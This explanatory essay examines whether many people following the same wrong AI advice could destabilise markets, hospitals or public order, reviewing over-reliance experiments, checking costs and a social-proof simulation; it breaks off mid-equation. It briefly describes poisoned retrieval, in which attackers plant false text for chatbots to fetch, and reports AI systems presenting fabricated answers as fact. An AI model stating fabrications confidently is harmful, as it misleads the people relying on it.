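# Do wrong AI signals that many people follow threaten social stability?

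## What is the worry about wrong AI signals?

A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information about the airline's fares for bereaved travellers. The customer took the dispute to a Canadian tribunal and won (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) lists the case alongside fabricated text in medical transcripts and invented citations in court filings.

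Those errors each hurt particular people. The larger worry is about numbers. People consult automated systems before they spend money, take a drug or choose a road, and very many of them consult the same few systems. If the guidance is wrong, or suddenly missing, a great many people could go wrong together, and markets, hospitals or public order might suffer for it. The worry breaks down into four claims:

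1. People follow signals that are wrong.
2. They cope badly when the signals stop.
3. Their errors coincide.
4. The coincidence disrupts something a society depends on.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. A driver may follow a satnav down the wrong road but still manage with a paper map when the satnav fails. A clinic may be helpless for a day when its software fails, while another clinic using different software works as usual. And millions of people can pick up the same false belief without consequence. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, which would matter very little even if many people believed it.

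Experiments on following wrong advice test the first claim, and the arithmetic of correlated error bears on the third, but neither can settle the fourth. The second claim differs somewhat from the others because it concerns missing guidance, which could cause trouble even if every signal had been right until the signals stopped.

### The terms

A signal is an alert, recommendation, route, forecast or answer that an automated system gives people to guide their actions. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues divide signals into two types. An attention signal tells people that a decision matters and leaves the decision to them. An action signal tells them what to do. A bank's fraud filter gives an attention signal when it flags a payment for review. So does a shop dashboard that the same researchers describe in INSEAD Knowledge, which flags a sudden drop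 in sales and leaves the manager to check the stock and competitors' prices. A navigation app that says "turn left" gives an action signal.

According to the paper, action signals carry more risk than attention signals when the data behind them are incomplete or noisy. This seems right, because a false attention signal usually leads only to a needless check, whereas following a wrong action signal is itself a mistake. But a missing attention signal, such as a smoke alarm that fails to sound, can do as much damage as any bad instruction.

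Over-reliance means accepting wrong automated guidance when one's own judgment, or a check, would have done better. Two habits lead to it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, as when a doctor sees that a scan contradicts the software but follows the software anyway. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because it has usually worked, as when the doctor never looks at the scan.

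Ideally, people would practise calibrated reliance, following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Nobody does this perfectly, and a sensible policy may involve following an occasional wrong signal. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100 and its user would be right 70 times alone. A user who always follows the system makes five errors instead of 30. Some of those five may count as over-reliance, because the user would have got them right alone, but working alone would still have led to many more errors overall. The number of wrong signals people follow is therefore not very informative until someone compares it with what they would have done without the system.

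The second claim involves deskilling, which is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a system takes over the task. Deskilling is probably not the only reason people would cope badly. An organisation may also have let go of the staff who used to do the work, or thrown out the paper forms.

The third claim can be measured by error correlation, which is how far two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, on a scale from -1 to 1. At 1 the two sources always err together, and at 0 one source's mistakes don't help predict the other's. Synchronised error is many people making the same mistake at about the same time because they share a source. It differs from herding, in which people copy others instead of acting on their own information. A depositor who joins a queue outside a bank because others are queuing is herding. If ten thousand depositors,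 each alone at home, ask the same chatbot whether the bank is safe and act on the same wrong answer, they have made a synchronised error. The two can also combine, if the chatbot's users form a queue and others join it because they see it.

### What would count as instability

Social stability means that markets, essential services, public order and trusted institutions hold up under stress. Outsiders can see when it fails. Prices swing sharply with no news to explain them, and exchanges halt trading. Hospitals, payment systems, power or transport stop serving people. Crowds riot or loot shops. Loss of trust takes the longest to detect because it counts only if it lasts, as when people keep avoiding a bank, a vaccine or an election long after the original error is known.

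Many separate losses can do serious harm without causing any of this. If a million people each lose $200 to bad advice, in different months and for different reasons, they lose $200 million in total, which may well justify regulation. But the banks stay open, and courts, insurers and refund desks can work through the cases one at a time, as the Canadian tribunal did. Losses are harder to absorb when they are concentrated and come at the same time. A hospital that can take ten extra patients a day, or 3,650 a year, would be overwhelmed if all 3,650 arrived on one morning.

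### How a signal comes to be wrong

The most familiar cause of wrong AI signals is model error. A chatbot's language model predicts the next likely word from patterns in its training data, and it can produce fluent falsehoods even when nobody intends to deceive. Shao expects more of these errors where the training data have gaps or the science is unsettled, and fewer on well-documented subjects. In one test that Shao cites, ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references when the questions concerned scientific topics with a broad consensus. Vague or contradictory questions also raise the error rate.

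Other causes lie outside the model:

- **Stale data.** The map still shows a bridge that closed last week.
- **A fault in the service.** A bad software update sends an alert to the wrong district, or sends none.
- **Manipulation.** Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and an attacker can plant false text where the search will find it. Shao calls this poisoned retrieval.
- **Fraud that only claims to use AI.** A seller advertises an AI trading system that does not exist. No model has made an error, but the customers still follow a wrong signal because they believe a machine produced it.

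These causes differ in how many people they affect. A model's misreading of one clumsy question misleads one person. The closed bridge affects every driver who relies on that map, and a planted page can mislead everyone whose question leads the system to fetch it. With manipulation, somebody also chooses the timing, which matters for stability.

Outsiders often find it hard to tell which cause is responsible for a falsehood. Shao points out that companies disclose little about their training data and methods, so even researchers struggle to trace a given falsehood to its origin.

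### How many people act on AI advice

Surveys mostly count use, which is looser than acting on advice. The figures below are all for the United States.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% said they use them daily. Some 42% search for information with them, 20% get medical advice and 13% get news. Among all adults, 44% use ChatGPT, or about nine in ten chatbot users, and 24% use Gemini, the next most popular product. This concentration makes the third claim initially plausible.

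AI summaries in search results reach even more people. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by December, 77% of adults came across them at least sometimes.

The surveys come closest to measuring action when they ask about health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on 3,488 adults whom Pew surveyed in June. Of these adults, 34% use chatbots for health, 25% use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. That 15% represents about 40 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. Nearly all the health users find the information at least somewhat helpful. This doesn't show that they did what the chatbot suggested, but deciding whether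 to see a doctor has real consequences.

How much damage a wrong answer could do depends on what else people consult, and the evidence on that is fairly reassuring. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* describes another Pew survey, of 5,111 adults, in which 85% got health information from doctors and other providers at least sometimes and only 22% from chatbots. About 73% used three or more sources. But a chatbot may be the only source for some people who can't or don't want to pay for a doctor. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) covers a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. Among those who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not.

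Reliance on chatbots is also low for election information, where shared error would be especially worrying. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found in October that only 8% of adults were using chatbots for this purpose. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. That suggests some wariness, though the figure covers only the errors people noticed.

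Chatbot surveys probably understate people's overall exposure to AI signals, because they leave out suggested routes, fraud alerts and many other things people don't think of as AI. Shao cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% realised it.

### How experts rate the risk

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks by expert opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which panel members answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the other members' anonymous answers and reasons. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

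The panel considered 24 risks over a five-year horizon. For each risk within their own expertise, members spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once assuming that organisations and governments take no new AI-specific precautions, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

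One of the 24 risks was "overreliance and unsafe use", on which 111 members claimed expertise. It ranked 20th by severity. All the experts, whatever their field, also picked the three risks that most concerned them, and overreliance ranked eighth by that measure. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may seem larger, or that people worry about things the severity scale does not fully capture. The panel gave all 24 risks, including overreliance, at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, even with pragmatic precautions.

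That 5% should not carry much weight. The panel members are specialists in AI risk without a track record in forecasting, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists give extreme outcomes much higher odds than proven forecasters do. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track, 163 took part, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The team describes the probabilities as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

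The ranking is more useful than the percentages, but its categories do not closely match the worry about wrong signals. The study's definition of over-reliance includes emotional dependence on chatbots, which has little to do with markets or hospitals. Wrong signals fall largely under a different risk, "false or misleading information", which ranked fifth, with a mean severity of 3.44 out of 5 and a 12.8% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes (95% interval 8.9% to 18.1%). Synchronised error has no category of its own, and the nearest, "multi-agent risks", concerns AI systems interacting with one another. An expert who feared exactly the four-claim chain would have had to divide that concern among several categories.

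The severity scale has a similar problem. Some of its criteria describe instability well, such as hospitals being unable to function ("substantial" harm) or several cities losing power ("severe" harm). But a financial loss of $100 million to $10 billion also counts as severe, even if it is spread as thinly as it was among the million people who lost $200 each.

The experts explained how the harm could arise more fully in their written comments than in their scores. One panellist argued that because AI tools are nearly accurate, people gradually lose their suspicion and then miss the big errors, which is a fair description of complacency. Another feared that judgment in healthcare, education and government would erode unnoticed, and that this would be very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI. A third said that lawyers have already caused harm by filing briefs with hallucinated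 content, and guessed that a single case could easily cost $10,000.

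## How often do people follow wrong automated advice?

In most experiments that give people wrong automated advice, more than half of the participants follow it. The rate depends a good deal on who gets the advice and how easily they can see that it is wrong. In some settings, people instead ignore advice that would have helped them.

### Quiz questions that the AI gets wrong

Over-reliance on automated advice is hard to measure because following a computer's advice is usually sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by choosing questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details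 online, so language models tend to make up an answer.

Every participant got the same six questions and could always write "I don't know" or leave a blank. The researchers randomly chose which participants would have access to the AI's answers. In the last three experiments, they paid about half the participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and nothing for "I don't know."

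The table shows results as percentages of all questions asked. The researchers number the experiments 1a, 1b, 2, 3 and 4, and did not report correct answers for 1a and 1b.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
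| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With the AI available, people almost stopped admitting that they didn't know, and they got far fewer answers right. In experiment 3, unpaid participants working alone got 28% of the questions right and 40% wrong, and declined to answer the other 32%. Those with the AI got 87% wrong. About 17 points of that 47-point rise are questions that people would otherwise have got right, which is over-reliance in the plainest sense. The other 30 points are questions that they would have left unanswered.

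Those 30 points hardly matter in a film quiz, but they might elsewhere. For example, someone who already has an answer about whether two medicines are safe together may not ask a pharmacist, whereas someone who admits to not knowing probably will.

Participants with the AI were also much surer of themselves. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants working alone rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, and those with the AI rated theirs at 76. (Having to give a rating may have encouraged people to guess, which would explain why so few of them said "I don't know" in that experiment even without the AI.)

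Payment helped a little. In experiment 3, which reminded people of the payment rule at every question, paid participants asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. They also got more answers right and said "I don't know" more often. Even so, based on the percentages in the table, paid participants with the AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it.

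These sums are tiny, although the basic fee for taking part was only 30 pence. People might take more care with their savings, and Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether larger stakes would close more of the gap. They had expected the AI to weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no sign of this in any of their three experiments. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that people with an AI system can still use their own judgment when they have a reason to. Experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), as summarised by Marcoccia and colleagues, are broadly consistent with this but less encouraging. People who consulted an AI that the researchers had secretly made inaccurate became less accurate and more confident, and incentives did not eliminate the effect.

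In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared beside the question whether or not the participant wanted it. The results were about as bad as when people had to ask for it. This setup is closer to how most people see AI answers, since more adults read AI summaries in search results than use chatbots.

These figures describe what people do when the advice is wrong, not how often it is wrong, and the researchers deliberately used a model that would fail. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three missed the hardest question but were often right on the others. People with one of those models might well have done better than the people working alone, who got little more than a quarter of the answers right. The researchers also didn't test whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually correct. People would probably follow a reliable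 system at least as readily as an unreliable one, but this design can't confirm it.

### Robots that lead people into danger

A wrong answer about a film is hard to spot and does little harm. Researchers led by the University of California, Merced instead tested a case where the danger was obvious and the robot guide had already proved unreliable. Nearly three in five participants followed it anyway, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026).

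*화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, describes the experiment in more detail. About 300 students wearing virtual-reality headsets toured a simulated building with a robot guide, which took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. Then a fire or a shooting began. During the fire, participants smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt hot air from a heater. During the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told participants to follow it, and 59% followed it past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for a less human-looking one. Participants who liked the robot were more likely to follow it.

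When the robot switched itself off instead of giving directions, every participant hid or fled to safety. People evidently took the danger seriously, so the robot's guidance must account for most of the difference between 59% and zero.

It is less clear why they followed the robot. They may have trusted its judgment, or they may have thought that following it was part of the experiment. The researchers seem to have worked hard to rule out the second explanation. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same set-up, in which the robot told participants that they could go wherever they liked, gave them two minutes to explore, and explained that they could use any visible exit. During the shooting, participants also saw other people in the simulation escape through nearby exits.

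But in the same version, a physical robot also met participants in the laboratory and explained the task to them. That gave it something of an experimenter's authority, which a satnav or a chatbot lacks, so 59% is probably too high an estimate of how many people would follow a machine without that authority. The group whose robot switched off can't show how much this authority affected people's choices, because those participants had no instruction to disobey. The use of virtual reality also makes the estimate less certain, because researchers have rarely compared how people behave in simulated and real emergencies, according to *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*.

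An older experiment in a real building found an even higher rate. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) used artificial smoke and fire alarms, and all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes before. Only mistakes during the emergency itself put people off, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, and even then some followed the robot towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

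People also defer to robots after they have made up their minds. In another Merced experiment, participants had to identify threats and decide whether to kill them, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of participants changed their minds when the robot disagreed, even though the researchers had warned them that its advice could be wrong. Participants felt more confident when the robot agreed with them and less confident when it didn't. A general warning that a system makes mistakes seems to do little if nothing shows people which advice is wrong.

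### Doctors who get wrong suggestions

Unlike students in a simulated building, doctors have specialist knowledge they can use to check automated advice. Experienced doctors follow wrong suggestions less often than inexperienced ones, though perhaps still too often.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

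With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. Part of each drop comes from losing whatever help a correct suggestion gave, so the drops overstate the harm compared with reading a scan unaided. The suggestions were also wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, presumably a much higher error rate than a hospital would accept. But the experiment shows that wrong advice can sway specialists on a task they trained for.

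*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below its level without AI. Correct advice raised their chance of a right decision tenfold, according to the review, though this probably refers to odds, since a probability can only rise tenfold if it starts at 10% or less. Their readiness to accept suggestions therefore helped or harmed their decisions a great deal, depending on whether the advice was right.

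Language models might lead people to follow wrong advice more often, because they express wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In a related study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians made better diagnoses when they saw a language model's list of possible diseases, while specialists did not improve. When the model's answers were biased, most of the benefit disappeared. Asking the model to reason further did not fix the problem.

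*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, came closer to ordinary practice. Physicians held simulated consultations while a voice-based AI system offered suggestions, and there was again a sign of over-reliance. The timing may matter because the suggestions arrived while the physicians were still gathering information, when a wrong idea could lead a doctor to skip the question that would have exposed it. A doctor who sees the same suggestion after examining the patient has more to compare it with.

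### When people reject good advice

Other research finds that people trust machines too little, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when it forecast better than a human did. People also give too little weight to human advice. According to research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, they typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, although moving halfway would make them more accurate.

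*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some of them randomly assigned to have access to a language model. Those with the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some of that gap may come from how the physicians questioned the model, but much of it seems to be because doctors also reject good advice.

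Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people also grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot when it makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. This finding and the Merced result, where a humanoid robot that had got lost twice still led 69% of people into danger, can both hold. Someone can be suspicious of a guide and still follow it when a fire breaks out and they have seconds to choose, whereas Ayaz and colleagues studied people making decisions with a robot face to face, with nobody's life at risk even in simulation.

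Whether people follow wrong advice also depends on when they see the system's mistakes and whether they have something else to rely on. In the forecasting experiments, participants had seen the algorithm's errors and could turn to another forecaster. In the evacuation experiments, participants had also seen the robot's errors, but during an unimportant tour, and they then had to act quickly in a building they didn't know. Only mistakes during the emergency itself discouraged people from following the robot. In the film quiz, people couldn't see the errors, and most had no good answer of their own.

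People seem most likely to follow wrong advice when they know little about the subject, can't see the error and have to decide quickly. They are more likely to reject advice, good or bad, when they are experts, have already formed a view or have just watched the system fail. Raising the stakes has a less predictable effect. People in the quiz were somewhat more careful when a few cents were at stake, but most of the Merced students followed the robot even in simulated mortal danger. Perhaps higher stakes help only when people also have time to think.

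In investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, researchers at City St George's, University of London, found that disliking AI did not reduce its influence on people's decisions. Surveys of trust are therefore a poor guide to how people will behave. The Americans who notice inaccurate news from chatbots, for example, may still act on the next answer they get.

### What the laboratory rates imply for ordinary life

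The harm from wrong AI advice depends on how often the advice is wrong, multiplied by how often people follow it when it is wrong and how often they would otherwise have done better. The experimenters set the error rate themselves, often far higher than in normal use. They then measured how often people followed wrong advice, or some mixture of that and how often people would otherwise have done better. These experiments therefore do not show that AI misleads most people most of the time.

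About 40 million American adults use chatbots to help them decide whether to see a doctor. Suppose each asks one such question a year, 3% of the answers are wrong in a way that matters, 60% of people follow a wrong answer, and half of those who follow one would have decided better without it. That would be roughly 360,000 bad decisions a year, or about 1,000 a day. Only the 40 million comes from a survey. The 60% is in line with the robot experiment, and the other numbers are guesses.

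A thousand bad decisions a day would be a serious public-health problem, and some of the people making them could die. But the errors would probably not disrupt the health system, because they would be scattered and their effects on clinics would partly cancel out. Some people would go unnecessarily, and others would stay home when they should have gone.

The same arithmetic gives the error rate below which people are better off with the advice. Suppose that doctors make the right decision 70% of the time alone, 90% of the time with correct advice and 20% of the time with wrong advice. Correct advice then raises their accuracy by 20 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by 50. If *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, the system helps them overall when 20 × (1 − *e*) is greater than 50 × *e*, or when *e* is below about 29%. A system that is wrong 5% of the time would therefore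 help them, even though they would look very gullible in an experiment that showed them only its errors. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the mistakes caused by wrong advice are deadlier than those that correct advice prevents, the acceptable error rate is lower.

People may follow wrong advice less often in ordinary life than in the laboratory. They can usually take longer, ask a friend or look elsewhere, and most American adults use three or more sources of health information. They also get feedback that a quiz doesn't give, such as the barrier a driver sees when a satnav suggests a closed road.

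Other differences raise the rate. People tend to consult AI systems about things they don't already know, and in the experiments they were least able to resist wrong advice on such things. These systems are also usually right, which encourages complacency. Most of the radiologists started to accept wrong suggestions after only ten correct ones, and a regular chatbot user may have seen thousands of correct answers.

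## Why do people stop checking?

People stop checking an automated system mainly because checks rarely find anything. After enough correct answers, their attention goes to other work. They may also decide, often sensibly, that another check isn't worth the time. Seeing colleagues skip checks could make people more likely to skip them too, but the best-developed account of how this habit would spread is a simulation.

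### Attention goes to other tasks

The classic evidence on complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, in some conditions and switched between high and low every ten minutes in others.

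After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. The constant routines included both a good one and a poor one, so predictability may matter as well as quality.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. They did worse when they also had to attend to steering and fuel. This is a bad sign for ordinary use of AI, since people usually consult it so they can get on with something else.

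A later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it. The review also found that automation bias affects both groups, as well as both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Experience may still reduce it, as it did among the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions. The review explains both problems largely in terms of attention.

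Not everyone accepts that the simulator results show complacency. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often an operator in such a task should ideally look at the automated part, and finds that this rate doesn't depend on the automation's reliability. By that standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Judging whether someone is complacent therefore requires a standard for how much checking is enough.

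### When a check is worth its cost

A simple standard compares what a check costs with what it saves. Checking pays when

cost of checking < chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided.

Suppose a wrong answer would cost the user $100, a check catches 80% of errors, and the time it takes is worth $2. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves $4 on average, which is more than the $2 it costs. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves only 80 cents on average, so the user is better off skipping it. Skipping it is not a bias, even though the user will sometimes accept a wrong answer that a check would have caught.

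The error rate above which checking is worthwhile depends on the potential loss and the user's skill. If the loss is $1,000, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.25%. If the loss is $100 and the user knows so little about the subject that they would catch only 20% of errors, checking is worthwhile only above 10%. People therefore have the least reason to check answers on subjects they know little about, which are often the subjects they need the most help with.

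The rule also means that more errors can go uncaught when a system improves. If a system gets 3% of 1,000 answers wrong and each missed error costs $100, the user checks every answer, catching 24 of the 30 errors and missing six. The checks cost $2,000 and the missed errors $600. If the error rate falls to 2%, the user stops checking and misses all 20 errors, which cost $2,000. The user is $600 better off, but more than three times as many errors go uncaught.

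This is fine if the user bears the whole loss. If other people bear part of it, the user will check less than those people would want. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this problem mathematically for workers and their employers. A worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The model's checking rule also accounts for the effort of redoing a task after finding an error, the chance that the second attempt fails, and the diminishing returns from closer checks.

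The worker in Huang and colleagues' model has no bias and acts in their own interest. But in the paper's illustrative numbers, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution, so some checks that the institution would want are not worth the worker's time. Huang and colleagues prove that, for this reason alone, AI can make a worker less valuable to the institution, even when it makes tasks succeed more often. They also find that tiny differences in how well people spot errors can determine whether they check carefully or not at all.

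Someone deciding whether to check a chatbot's claim that a bank is failing would probably weigh the risk to their own savings against the few minutes it would take to check. They have little reason to consider the harm a bank run would do to everyone else. So even if all users checked as much as was good for them individually, there could be too little checking to protect society against shared errors.

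The rule so far assumes that the chance of catching an error is fixed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human supervision of AI, points out that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. If a reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 40% as errors became rare, the error rate needed to justify a check in the first example would double to 5%. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon's analysis showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate.

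The volume of AI output makes this worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that an AI system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week, which go through human review. The figure doesn't show how closely anyone reads them. But time spent on one change is unavailable for the others, so as the number of changes grows, each careful check keeps more of them waiting.

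### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check a system less when it is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge whether each applicant was good enough at maths for an interview. The applications were based on real people who had taken a maths test, so each judgement had a right answer.

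Recruiters worked either without AI or with recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their system was and had eight practice rounds with feedback. The main results cover the next 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

Recruiters with the 85% system followed its recommendation about 74% of the time, compared with 53% for those with the 75% system. They also spent less time on each application, roughly 19 seconds against 30. This fits the checking rule well. However, recruiters without any AI spent about 20 seconds, so most of the difference came from the worse system slowing people down.

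The evidence is weaker for the paper's best-known finding, that recruiters with the worse AI made better decisions. They scored higher than recruiters with the better AI on a ten-point scale that took confidence into account, but the difference was only borderline significant. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

More fundamentally, the recruiters as a group would have done better if they had relied more on the better system. They made the right decision about 74% of the time with it, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Some of them may still have relied on it too much, or fallen asleep at the wheel, as Dell'Acqua puts it. The experiment is good evidence that people check a more accurate system less, but weak evidence that this harms their decisions.

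### People can't tell which answers to check

The rule assumes that people know roughly how likely an answer is to be wrong. They do seem to respond to the other parts of the calculation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more noticeable. Paying people for accuracy in the film quiz had a similar effect.

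People also say they check more when it matters. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a chatbot's answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said never. Stakes and the fear of relying on something false influenced the choice. One participant, for example, liked to verify information for a university essay. When people did not check, the usual reason seemed to be that they did not know enough to do so, as the rule would predict.

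*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) gives a less flattering picture. Asked whether they often double-check AI answers, people on average rated themselves only slightly above the midpoint of the scale. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate until proven otherwise. High-stakes subjects were a reason to double-check for 38.9% of them. These are all self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

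People can't easily pick out the wrong answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared how people checked a language model's correct and incorrect answers. When the answers came with no indication of uncertainty, the experiment found no evidence that people checked the wrong ones more than the right ones. Some indications of uncertainty helped. With one, participants clicked on a link for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. With another, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones.

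A user may check a sensible share of answers and still waste most of the effort. If 3% of answers are wrong and a user checks a tenth of all answers at random, the checks will cover only about a tenth of the errors. A user who could pick out the most doubtful tenth might cover most of the errors with the same effort. The average error rate also understates the risk for anyone who asks about obscure subjects, where chatbots make more mistakes.

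### How the habit could spread

Everything so far concerns people who decide alone. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) examines what happens when people can see one another. The paper simulates 400 people who each face 100 tasks in sequence. They can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and check its answer.

Each choice has a value to the simulated person. Working alone is worth the chance of success minus the effort. Accepting the AI's answer is worth the person's trust in it minus a small penalty for using it. Checking adds a further penalty but gives the person a chance to correct a wrong or partly right answer. The person usually picks the most valuable choice.

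People learn from experience how far to trust the AI. When they check an answer, they find out whether it was right, partly right or wrong, but when they accept it unchecked, they get a weaker impression that tends to make the answer look better than it was. People who stop checking therefore lose their best source of evidence that they should start again. In the simulation, people whose checks exposed a poor AI ended up trusting it slightly less than people who did not see its errors (0.497 against 0.534 on a scale from 0 to 1).

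Biswas then connects the people in networks. If they only share their experiences of the AI, their trust converges but over-reliance hardly changes, whether the network is random or has a few very well-connected members. This makes sense because everyone's experience comes from the same AI and the same kind of task, so sharing it brings extreme levels of trust closer to the average without changing the average.

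In Biswas's model, accepting an answer unchecked becomes more attractive when people see that more of their contacts did so on the previous task. With this social proof, over-reliance rises from about 0.30 to 0.51, and the share of tasks on which people check the AI falls from 29% to less than 1%.

The scores of 0.30 and 0.51 are averages over all tasks, not shares of people. Each wrong answer that someone accepts unchecked counts as 1, and each partly right one counts as ½. Even someone who relies on the AI perfectly sensibly will score above zero, because some unchecked answers will be wrong or only partly right. Both scores also come from a deliberately difficult setting, with a poor AI and hard tasks. People in that setting trust the AI at only about 0.5, so 0.51 is probably close to the maximum score, with nearly everyone accepting nearly every answer. With a good AI, easy tasks and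 no networks, the score was only 0.03.

#### Whether checking collapses suddenly

A simplified version of the model shows how a population could tip. People choose only between accepting answers unchecked and being careful. If *u* is the share who accept unchecked, the population settles where

*u* = σ(θ(*su* − *c*)).

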